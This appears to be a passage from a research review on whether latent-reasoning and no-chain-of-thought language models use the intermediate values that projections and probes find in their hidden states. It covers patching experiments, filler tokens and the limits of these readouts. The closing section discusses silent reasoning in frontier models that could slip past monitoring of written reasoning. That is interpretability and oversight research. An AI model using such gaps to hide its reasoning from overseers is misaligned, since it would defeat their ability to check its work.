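Suppose the 40 in Carmen's hidden states is no accident, and the model really did multiply 5 by 8. It could still have reached 70 another way and left the 40 unused. A number in a hidden state can support three different claims, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment on Carmen's problem | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
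| The hidden state contains the value | Project the state, or train a probe on it | 40 is in the top ten |
| The value follows the question | Change 8 sudokus to 9 | 40 becomes 45 |
| The answer depends on the value | Keep the question and overwrite the 40 with a 45 | The answer changes from 70 to 75 |

The backtracking counts are relevant only to the first claim. Editing the question makes an accidental match much less likely, but the answer should become 75 whether or not the model uses the 45 to compute it. To find out whether the answer depends on the 40, an experimenter has to change the 40 without changing the question.

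### Forward chaining

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's forward chaining tests whether values follow the question. In one of their problems, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals ever given out, and the task is to find how many were given out. CODI on Llama correctly answers 390.

The procedure works as follows:

1. At each position, take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. At the third latent position, this is 17.
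2. Collect the numbers that could have produced it. These are the numbers in the question, the top number at every earlier position, and all the numbers in the top-ten list one position back (for Coconut) or two positions back (for CODI).
3. Find every way to get the result by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three of these numbers. For 17, there are two candidates, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.
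4. Test a candidate on three edited questions. Each edit changes a number that the candidate relies on. The candidate passes if the top number at the same position changes to the value it predicts.
5. If the candidate passes too few tests, try the next one.
6. Once every position has a step, start from the step that gives the final answer and work backward, adding the steps that produced its operands. The solution counts as verified if all of its steps do.

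These are the results for the two candidates at the third position:

| Edit | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested 22 − 5 on the first three edits, and it passed all three. The rival step passed only one of its three edits (to 23, 6 and 20), so only the most lenient setting could accept it. Even at that setting, the published procedure tries steps with fewer operands first, so it would accept 22 − 5 before reaching the wrong step.

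The next step, 22 + 17 = 39, passes all three tests at the fifth position. The last step, 39 × 10 = 390, passes two of the three at the answer position. The solution therefore counts as verified if each step must pass at least one or two tests, but not if each must pass all three.

The projections for this problem also show why a verified solution may not be the one the model uses. The top number at the second position is 39, before the 17 appears. Forward chaining finds no step for it, but 22 + 22 − 5 gives 39 if a step may use the 22 twice. When the 5 becomes a 6, the third position correctly changes to 16, the number of medals for Izzy, so the sum should be 38. Instead, the top number at both the second and the fifth position is 40, and the model answers 400. It may have worked out the total directly from the question, without using the 17. However, 38 does rank second at both positions,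 and one example isn't enough to tell.

On the 460 problems with distinct, single-token numbers, forward chaining found and verified a solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one test. This fell to 84% with two tests and 67% with all three.

The 67% is the most informative of these figures. A wrong step that passes each test a third of the time has a 70% chance of passing at least one of three, but only a 4% chance of passing all three. Correct steps are also more likely to fail under the strictest setting. A three-step solution has to pass nine tests, so if the tests are independent, a verification rate of 67% requires a pass rate of about 96% on each (0.96⁹ ≈ 0.69).

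The rates are much lower for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it gets a problem wrong, which makes a miscalculation more likely. The test may also widen the gap. A model that calculates unreliably on the original question will probably do so on the edited ones, so a step can fail the test even if the model attempted it every time.

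Moving from GPT-2 to Llama lowers Coconut's rate by up to 49 points, while CODI's changes by at most 8. Coconut on Llama seems to solve many problems without leaving a sequence of steps that this method can detect.

### Overwriting a stored value

The most direct evidence that answers depend on stored values comes from a research sprint on CODI, published in December 2025. The researchers trained their own CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B and tested it on 20 problem templates filled with numbers from 1 to 10. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then every member recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24. The third latent position projects to the first result, here 8, and the fifth to the second, here 16.

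The researchers overwrote one latent position at a time with an average vector from other problems. When those problems had the same intermediate values as the original, accuracy stayed the same, so whatever else the original vector contained was not needed. When they had different values, accuracy fell noticeably, but only at the third or fifth position. Replacing the last two positions with random vectors did not reduce accuracy.

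A fall in accuracy could just mean that the replacement disrupted the model, so the researchers checked whether the model gave the wrong answer that the new value implies. If a vector for 20 replaces the one for 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model almost never gave the implied answer without a replacement. It did so much more often with a replacement at the fifth position, and a random vector had much less effect. Still, in many cases the answer didn't change as predicted.

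One reason may be that the question still contains the original numbers. The researchers found signs of the intermediate results and the final answer in the hidden states over the question itself, so the model can partly solve the problem before its latent tokens begin. To prevent this, they averaged the hidden states over the question across 50 versions with different numbers, which preserved the type of problem but obscured the numbers. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Putting back the original latent tokens raised it to about 20%. Average vectors from other problems with the same two intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values did not improve accuracy.

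For this model, the two intermediate values are enough to recover about a third of its accuracy, and little else in the latent tokens seems to help. This is good evidence that CODI uses the values, at least on problems with exactly two intermediate results and small numbers. The sprint didn't test the longer and more varied problems in GSM8k-Aug.

It also found that the intermediate values had high probability even when the model answered incorrectly. This means many mistakes on these problems probably happen after the model has the right intermediate results, as in Bailey's allowance problem. Having the right values therefore does little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones here, although Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main evidence relies on such a distinction.

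In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, transplanting all the latent tokens at once moved the model's answer toward the donor problem's answer, and did so more reliably than transplanting written steps. The paper concludes that latent tokens carry a transferable plan, but they may carry only the donor's answer. In Carmen's problem, for instance, Coconut's last latent position already has 70 as its top token, so transplanting that position might be enough to produce 70 without the 30 or the 40. Overwriting a single intermediate value avoids this ambiguity because the implied answer belongs to neither problem.

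### Whether the model needs its latent tokens

An answer can't depend on a value in the latent tokens if it doesn't depend on the latent tokens at all. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used two tests to check whether answers depend on these tokens. In the first, called early stopping, they cut the latent reasoning short after zero to six tokens, made the model answer, and noted when its answer first matched the one from a full run. In the second, they left the reasoning at full length but replaced each token with the average token at that position across many problems. An average token resembles the model's usual latent tokens but contains no information specific to the question.

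The arithmetic results differ a lot between models. The last column subtracts the loss from each model's accuracy on the 1,194 problems in the backtracking search, so it is approximate.

| Model | Share of latent tokens used before the final answer first appears | Accuracy lost with average tokens | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 54% | 26.0 points | 8% |
| CODI on GPT-2 | 44% | 31.5 points | 12% |
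| Coconut on Llama | 20% | 5.8 points | 31% |
| CODI on Llama | 31% | 25.0 points | 32% |

Both GPT-2 models lose most of their accuracy without question-specific latent tokens. Coconut on Llama loses only about a sixth of its accuracy, and on average it reaches its final answer after about one of its six latent tokens. Yet when the backtracking search can use numbers from the question, it finds a known solution for at least 65% of this model's correct answers.

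The answers counted in these two figures must overlap. Suppose the model loses 16 of every 100 correct answers with the average tokens, and few of its wrong answers become correct. Even if the search had found a solution in all 16, there would still be at least 49 where the search finds a solution and the model answers correctly without it. So for about half of this model's correct answers, the latent tokens contain a solution that the model doesn't need.

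On logic puzzles, the latent tokens make almost no difference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used two datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, whose questions contain statements such as "Every bompus is a wumpus". In PrOntoQA, the model has to decide whether a claim about an individual is true, and in ProsQA, it has to decide which of two categories an individual belongs to. Replacing the latent tokens with average ones changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In early stopping, the models nearly always gave their final answer before the first latent token. By contrast, the GPT-2 model that writes out its reasoning first reached its final answer on ProsQA after 92% of its steps.

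A model can solve every PrOntoQA puzzle without reasoning by starting from the individual and always moving to the category that the question mentions most often. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that the models do this, but it would explain why the models don't need latent tokens.

A search might find the whole reference solution in the latent tokens for such a puzzle. The count would then accurately describe the hidden states, but it would be almost no evidence of how the model got its answer, because the model had the answer before it produced those tokens.

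*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* shows how far readable values and useful tokens can come apart in arithmetic. The researchers removed the latent tokens from four models built on GPT-2:

| Model | Accuracy with latent tokens | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Learned tokens in place of Coconut's feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 30.8% | 39.1% |

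The model with learned tokens goes through the same training stages as Coconut, but its extra inputs are the same for every question. Its projections match reference results more often than CODI's do, yet it loses 5 points when the tokens are removed, while CODI loses 16. This suggests that the match rate doesn't measure how much a model uses the values.

The model trained with mixed stages performs better without its latent tokens. Its training included some examples from other stages, which may have contained complete written solutions. Perhaps it goes back to writing out its steps when the tokens are missing. Its score without them, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% of a model that always writes out its steps.

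These removal tests can miss latent tokens that a model uses but doesn't need, because the model may switch to another way of reaching the answer when they are removed. To check for this, the researchers ran a model on a different problem and copied in the latent states from the original one. On arithmetic, copying all the states moved the output strongly back toward the original, even for the model that does better without latent tokens. Copying a single state had only a small effect. On logic puzzles, copying the latent states had no effect, which agrees with the removal tests.

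The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the tokens. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set one latent token at a time to zero. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K, though mostly under 10% on commonsense questions. But zero is an unusual input, and may disrupt even a model that ignores what the tokens normally contain. In CODI on Llama, for example, Jin and colleagues found that setting the latent tokens to zero changed 37% of the answers on ProsQA. Replacing them with average tokens changed only 0.4%, and replacing them with random noise of the usual size changed 1.4%.

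### How dependence changes during training

The training methods for Coconut and CODI reward correct answers, which a model can produce without following the required steps. Jin and colleagues studied whether models follow those steps more or less faithfully as training continues.

They edited ProsQA puzzles by changing a single statement so that the other of the two offered categories became correct. A computer search confirmed the new answer each time, and 405 of the 500 test puzzles allowed such an edit. Responsiveness is the share of originally correct answers that change to the new correct answer. These are the rates for the GPT-2 models, each at the point in training where it did best on separate validation puzzles:

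| Model | Responsiveness |
|---|---|
| Writes out its steps | 72.5% |
| Coconut | 16.6% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| Trained to answer directly | 0.3% |

Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four. The model that writes its steps answered most of the edited puzzles correctly, although the edits may have made them slightly unusual. Late in training, Coconut got 97% right when Jin and colleagues made edits that left the correct answer unchanged, compared with 21% when the edits changed the answer. So Coconut can handle edited puzzles, but it tends to repeat its original answer.

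CODI was unresponsive from the start, but Coconut lost responsiveness during training. Much of the loss came in a single pass through the training data, when training replaced the third written step with a latent token. In that pass, responsiveness fell from 68% to 38%, while accuracy rose from 80% to 84%. Responsiveness fell most on three-step puzzles, since they no longer had any written steps. When Jin and colleagues delayed replacing the third step by six passes, the loss also came six passes later, so the replacement seems to have caused it.

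Arithmetic gives a more encouraging result when the model has to produce a number. Jin and colleagues replaced all of Coconut's latent tokens with random noise at the start and end of latent training and counted how many answers changed:

| Task | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K, choosing between two answers | 32% | 10% |
| GSM8K, producing the number | 64% | 87% |

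Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran their search in the setting shown in the last row. The model may be able to choose between two answers from a rough idea of the right size, so it has less need for exact intermediate results. But Jin and colleagues trained a separate model for each format, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the format alone.

Jin and colleagues partly prevented the loss on ProsQA by training each latent token to predict, through the model's output matrix, the category that the missing written step would have reached. At the end of training, responsiveness was 30%, compared with 10% for an otherwise identical run.

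This training would also make the reference steps easier to find by vocabulary projection, because it rewards the model for storing them in its hidden states. A high count in such a model would be unsurprising, and researchers would still need to change the stored values to learn whether the model used them. Even with this training, 70% of the originally correct answers failed to change as they should.

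### Readable and usable information

A model may fail to use a value because the value is in a form that later computation can't work with. A probe can hide this problem, since it learns its own way of reading the state. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how this happens during pretraining. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. It compares the scores for the two words, and the difference between them is

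(w_is − w_are) · h

where h is the hidden state and w_is and w_are are the rows of the output matrix for the two words. The model can tell singular from plural only along the direction w_is − w_are. If the hidden state separates them along another direction, a probe can learn to read the difference, but the model's choice doesn't reflect it. In Pythia-6.9B, the hidden states encoded whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own output did.

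The same gap can appear in a fully trained model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer in cases where the model had picked the wrong one of about 50 candidate values. The probe recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured how long this gap lasts as a model works through a problem. They gave models short Python programs that output a single digit. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the correct digit from the last token's hidden state. They then copied that state into a second run, which contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. If the second run produced the correct digit, the model's own layers could decode the state without the probe.

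In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the model could decode it. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth. The test is strict, though, because later layers in a normal run can still attend to the code, so a state may be useful to them before it is enough on its own.

On some programs, the model never got past this gap. When the researchers nested function calls three deep instead of one, the share of programs that the model decoded and answered correctly fell from 61% to 2.5%. The probe could first read the answer at about the same layer as before, so it alone would not have revealed the problem. When the answer was readable but the model never settled on a digit, the researchers copied the early state into the last few layers, which corrected 22% to 38% of the answers, depending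 on the type of program. In those corrected cases, the model could use the answer, but its normal computation didn't bring it into a usable form in time.

In other failures, a middle layer held the right value in a state that the model could decode, but later layers changed it into a wrong answer. The share of such cases rose from 25% for programs with two arithmetic steps to 48% for programs with four.

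This problem affects the backtracking search less than it affects a probe, because the search reads the last layer with the model's own output matrix. A 40 at the top of that list is in a form the model could write out as text. But a latent reasoning model feeds the vector back in as input instead of writing out the 40, so its early layers have to recover the 40 from the vector, or later positions have to retrieve it through attention. Vocabulary projection doesn't test whether either happens. The patching experiments on CODI do, because an overwritten value can affect the answer only if the model reads it.

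A model can also have every component of a solution and fail to combine them. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed vision-language models a grid of cards, each with properties such as price, weight and colour. In the hardest version, the model had to choose, from eight cards, three that fit the budget and were compatible with one another. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but only 20% of its selections met all the conditions.

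Reading the cards separately is easier than reading them in a grid, so Dai and colleagues also asked about individual cards while the model could see all eight. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered all of these questions correctly for 362 grids but made a valid selection for only 6% of those grids.

They then trained probes on the hidden states just before the model began its selection. One set of probes predicted whether a card belonged to the correct selection, and another predicted whether the model's selection would be valid. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With eight cards, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 on which cards belonged and 0.52 to 0.61 on whether the model would succeed. The probes were therefore somewhat better at identifying the right cards than at predicting whether the model would choose them.

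A score of about 0.7 is modest, and each probe makes a prediction about only one card. Eight separate predictions may not form a valid selection, so these results don't show that the model had solved the problem internally. A search that gives credit for single values has the same limitation, because a model's hidden states may encode both the 30 and the 40 even if the model never adds them.

Dai and colleagues also tried to repair wrong selections by replacing hidden states. They changed one card outside the solution to make it look attractive, kept the grids where this made the model go wrong, and copied in the hidden states from the original grid. With four cards, copying every state in the prompt at the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B corrected 96% of the mistakes, while states from an unrelated grid corrected none. Replacing every state so early is almost the same as showing the model the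 original picture, so a high correction rate is expected there. The rate was still 88% at layer 24 but fell to 3% at layer 27, where replacing the prompt's states could rarely correct the selection, whatever a probe might have read from them.

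## Large general-purpose models that answer without written steps

Coconut and CODI learned to reason without written steps from the same kind of worked solution that researchers later looked for in their hidden states, so the high counts may be an artifact of training. Researchers can check this by asking a large model not trained to compress written steps to answer immediately, then looking for intermediate results in its hidden states.

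Early studies used questions that chain two facts. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues gave language models prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looked for signs of Stevie Wonder, who links the two facts but isn't named in the prompt. According to a review by Brauer and colleagues, the models identified him internally, but there was weaker evidence that they then looked up his mother. The same year, Eden Biran and colleagues traced the first lookup to early layers and the second to later ones. When they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, the model correctly answered up to 66% of the questions it had got wrong. It had apparently found the linking fact too late originally, leaving too few layers for the second lookup.

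A model can do more computation without writing out intermediate steps. Filler tokens give it more positions to compute over, and some models run the same layers several times, which adds depth.

### What filler tokens add

Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Neither had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning. In each prompt, they told the model to answer immediately and gave it five examples, each with a question, filler and a final answer, but no steps. The filler was a row of dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet.

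The table gives accuracy without filler and then with it:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus atomic number of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Several made-up variables, some defined through others | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

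(Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations.)

With counting filler, DeepSeek had a net gain of three points on two-fact addition, as 9% of the questions went from wrong to right and a smaller number went from right to wrong.

The content of the filler hardly matters as long as it is orderly. Dots, numbers and letters help about equally, but accuracy on one-fact addition is about 10 points lower with scrambled sequences. Filler before the question doesn't help, presumably because those positions can't attend to a later question. The effect varies between models of similar size. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on letter position and nothing on addition.

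The ability to benefit from filler tokens seems fairly new. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. The next year, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small models could learn to use dots, but only with training designed for the purpose. Ryan Greenblatt later found that recent commercial models benefit without such training. On questions that chain three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

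### Decoding the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues wanted to recover intermediate values without knowing them in advance. Their method needs no labels or training:

1. Record the hidden state at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply vocabulary projection to each state in the second half of the layers, which gives a probability for each of about 129,000 tokens.
3. For each token, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions in the set.
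4. Add up the differences over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
5. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or names the first model was thinking about.

Steps 2 to 4 give each token v the score

score(v) = Σ [P(v | ℓ, p) − P̄(v | ℓ, p)]

where P is the probability at layer ℓ and position p, P̄ is its average across questions, and the sum runs over all layers and positions.

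Fifty dots give about 1,600 projections to search, compared with seven in the backtracking search. With so many lists, almost any number would appear in at least one by chance. Pooling the lists reduces the effect of these chance matches, because one or two appearances add little to a number's total.

The subtraction helps remove tokens that score highly on every question, such as traces of the prompt's formatting. It raised the stronger judge's success on two-fact addition from 74% to 82% with ten dots. With counting filler, it sometimes made results worse because it also suppressed numbers the model needed. The subtraction also requires a batch of similar questions, which an auditor examining a single suspicious answer may not have.

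One of the published lists that the judge works from has the Chinese word for boron, element 5, at the top. Further down are "Neptune", the numbers 93 and 5, "Np" and "Californ". Np is the symbol for neptunium, element 93, so the question was probably about boron and neptunium. Their atomic numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so "Californ" may be a trace of the sum.

The judge sees neither the question nor the model's answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each served as judge. For the version without a judge, Brauer and colleagues check whether the value is among the top two numbers in the list, or the top two words if it is a name. For two-fact addition, both facts have to be there. These are the results for questions that the model answered correctly:

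| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

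The 35.2% looks worse than it is because both facts must take the top two places, so a single other number there, such as their sum, causes a miss. If the top ten numbers count, the rate rises to 76.5% for DeepSeek V3 and about 95% for Kimi K2, still without a judge.

### Equations as a reference solution

The additions say little about which method a model uses. The second number in Mozart's question is random, so the model can hardly get to 128 without the 35. Equations leave more choice, and they come closest to the word problems in earlier searches. In one example, the model has to work out

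50 × 2 = 100, 100 − 21 = 79, 79 × 2 = 158, 158 − 29 = 129

where 50 is the given value of one variable and 79 is the value of another that depends on it. A model could skip the 79 by simplifying the equations first. Doubling twice gives 200, and 200 − 71 is also 129. The 82% in the table is the rate for values like this 79, so DeepSeek V3 usually does seem to compute the variable as the question defines it.

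The other values in the chain are harder to find:

| Value | In the example | Among top two numbers | Among top ten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given value | 50 | 2% | 51% |
| First product | 100 | 11% | 64% |
| Second variable | 79 | 82% | 97% |
| Second product | 158 | 61% | 93% |
| Answer | 129 | 22% | 80% |

The given value is the hardest to find even though it appears in the question, so the lists do not just repeat the prompt. Similarly, CODI's latent tokens contain results but often not the operands.

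The 82% is a share of individual values, so the share of complete solutions must be lower. A search that accepts numbers from the question would still need to find 100, 79 and 158. Even with ten places, it could find all three at most 64% of the time, which is the rate for the first product. If no two misses fall on the same question, the rate would be 54%. On four-step word problems, the backtracking search finds a complete solution in 79% of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 and 50% of CODI's. The methods differ too much for a close comparison. For example, the pooled list ignores order but has room for far fewer numbers than seven separate lists. Still, DeepSeek V3's rate is in the same range, even though it had no training on compressed solutions.

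When the top number isn't the second variable, it is usually another value from the same chain. The top number belongs to the chain in about 95% of questions. Checking whether it does is stricter than comparing with random solutions, because the prompt also contains variables that are irrelevant to the answer. A model that combined the question's numbers at random would often rank one of those variables, or a product involving one, at the top.

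### What the judge contributes

A judge that is good at chemistry could name two atomic numbers without finding either of them in the list, much as an activation verbalizer might solve a problem itself. Brauer and colleagues tested this on two-fact addition by changing what Sonnet could see:

| What Sonnet sees | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Only the numbers in the list | 36.4% | 73.1% |
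| The full list, with both correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |

Given only numbers, the judge, Sonnet, does no better than taking the top two. Its advantage must therefore come from the words, such as the names of elements. Replacing the correct numbers also lowers its success sharply. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge uses the words to pick numbers from the list and doesn't generate them.

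That is probably right for most questions, but Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's lists after the researchers had removed them. It can only have inferred them from the rest of the list. Anyone who sees "boron" and "Np" can look up 5 and 93. The names of the elements are in the question, so their presence in the hidden states shows only that DeepSeek V3 processed the question. The random numbers may also have lowered Sonnet's success rate, which could be even higher with the words alone.

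The rates without a judge are therefore safer evidence for two-fact addition. The same caution may apply to the capitals task, since a judge that sees "Haryana" in the list can supply Chandigarh on its own. The replacement test didn't cover this task. The equations avoid the problem because their variables have meaningless names, and the judge adds almost nothing there.

In another control, the judge received the list from a different question in the same task, and its success rate fell to about 1% or less. This rules out lucky guesses based on the type of question, but not inference from the names, because the names change along with the list.

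### Moving filler states between questions

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information stored at the dots by transplanting it from one question to another. At every layer, the model stores vectors for each position that later positions can read through attention. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and another for Elizabeth I's plus 93 (162). The researchers would run the model on both questions, replace the vectors stored at the dots in the Mozart run with those from the Elizabeth run, and let the model answer.

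Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer (162 here) rose from about 96th to about 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On 409 pairs of equations, the donor's answer rose from about 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of those pairs, mostly to some other wrong answer, and the model gave the donor's answer in only 6% of all the pairs.

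These effects are large for the ranking but small for the answer. One reason is that the question is still in the prompt, so the model can look up Mozart's age again. The attention measurements only partly support this, because at layer 40 of DeepSeek V3 the answer position gives 16% of its attention to the question without filler but only 3% to 4% with it. Much of the attention that the question loses moves to the filler dots.

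DeepSeek V3 gets 54% of the one-fact additions right without the filler dots and 72% with them. If few answers go from right to wrong when the dots are added, about three quarters of the answers it gets right with the dots would have been right without them. For the equations, the share would be about half. So a value at the dots may be a second copy of something the model also computes at the answer position.

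The transplants also cannot show whether the dots carry the donor's fact or its finished sum, because in every pair both would move the model toward the same answer. If the dots carried Elizabeth's age, 69, the model would move toward 162, as it would if they carried only the sum. A pair with different second numbers could separate the two. With Elizabeth's age plus 40 as the donor, a stored 69 would still push the answer to Mozart's question toward 162, whereas a stored sum would push it toward 109.

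A more targeted experiment on two-fact addition makes the stored-sum explanation less likely. At 12 of the prompts' 53 filler positions, the first fact was readable in a substantial share of questions. Transplanting all 53 positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting those 12 raised it by 65, and transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12. For the second fact, 16 positions accounted for 49 of 58 places. So the positions where a fact is readable by projection are also the ones that most influence the answer. The sum appears mostly at the end of the sequence, so many of these positions probably affect the answer through the fact itself.

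This is better evidence than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's for Coconut, where nobody has shown that the positions in a successful search are the ones that matter. But outright switches were even rarer here, at 4.4% for the 12 positions and 1.1% for the 16.

### Both facts and no sum

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's searches succeed more often on correct answers, but in two-fact addition the facts themselves show no such pattern. Brauer and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with ten dots:

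| | DeepSeek V3, correct | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, correct | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts in the top two | 34% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| Correct sum in the top two | 22% | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| Correct sum in the top ten | 54% | 15% | 46% | 14% |

Both facts are easier to find when the answer is wrong. Brauer and colleagues attribute this to competition, since when the sum is in the top two, only one of the facts can be there with it. If we leave out the questions where this happens, the rates for Kimi K2 become about 82% for both right and wrong answers, so competition explains the whole difference. For DeepSeek V3, they become 43% for right answers and 57% for wrong ones, so something else must contribute.

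The missing sum is weaker evidence than it seems for the reading that the models recall both atomic numbers and then fail to add them. We would expect to see the number the model is about to write, which is the correct sum only when its answer is right. If it adds 74 and 6 and gets 81, the correct 80 may never appear, even though the model attempted the addition. Searching the lists for the model's wrong total would show how often this happens.

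The results are different for capitals. The correct city is in the top two for 58% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, and for Kimi K2 the rates are 58% and 42%. For some of the wrong answers, the model probably never recalled the city. A search can therefore help locate a mistake, but only if it reports which value is missing, because all-or-nothing scoring would not distinguish a failure to recall a capital from an error in addition.

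### How far the filler results extend

These experiments partly address the concern about training. The results also hold for Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. When the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, filler raised its accuracy on two-fact addition from 39% to 48%. The two facts were the top two numbers for 81% of its correct answers, a measurement that did not use a judge.

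Kimi K2.5 can also produce the filler itself. When the prompt asked it not to reason in words and gave examples with filler, it followed the format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a single number or name at each step. They expect a goal or an intention to deceive to be harder to find. The method also can't detect computation in directions that the output matrix doesn't display. Most of the analyses used compressed versions of the models, but repeating the DeepSeek V3 analysis of two-fact addition at higher precision gave similar results. A Jacobian lens found the values at the same layers and positions as ordinary projection.

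### Models that repeat layers

The evidence is much less clear for Huginn-3.5B, which gets extra computation by running some of its layers repeatedly. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of projection to look for intermediate results in the model.

Huginn has eight blocks of layers. Two process the input, four form a loop, and two, called the coda, turn the result into a prediction. With 16 passes through the loop, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks. The loop plays a similar role to Coconut's feedback, but it runs within a single position, so it adds no latent tokens to the sequence.

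Lu and colleagues applied ordinary vocabulary projection to the output of every block, as well as a "coda lens", which first passes the hidden state through the two coda blocks. The two lenses decoded the same state very differently. After the fourth block of the loop, ordinary projection produced tokens such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first block, ordinary projection produced mostly numbers, while the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification".

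The fourth block is the only one whose output goes to the coda, so it makes sense that the coda lens works there. But a researcher who applied only ordinary projection to that block would find almost no numbers and might conclude that the model wasn't calculating.

Even with the better lens for each block, Lu and colleagues found little sign of step-by-step work. They took 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and tracked the ranks of the intermediate result (6) and the answer (7) through the loop. Both rose quickly in the early passes, with no clear stage in which the 6 ranked high but the 7 did not.

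This can't be attributed to repeated layers alone, because Huginn solves only 19% of three-number problems like (9 + 8) × 2, and some of its 67 correct answers may be lucky guesses, with no calculation to find. On GSM8K without written steps, its accuracy rises from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, and more passes don't help. When it writes its steps, it scores 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly the answer has to follow the required format.

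A count of reference solutions in Huginn's hidden states would be low with any lens because the model can't solve the problems. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that its reasoning may be too subtle or too spread out for these tools to detect, and they suggest trying activation patching next. A stronger model with the same design would be a fairer test of whether repeated layers make reasoning harder to read.

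One such model may already be in use. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this kind of design, called "recurrent depth".

### How much frontier models now solve silently

Astra can do more without written steps than Huginn can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, gave them maths problems to solve without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, puts Astra's limit at problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

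*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a broader set of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra solves half the time without writing its reasoning take people between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly every task in the set. Based on models up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected silent reasoning to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. Astra's largest gains came on puzzles and other tasks where each step depends on the one before. Extra passes through the same layers should help most with such tasks, but the scores alone can't show that they caused the gains.

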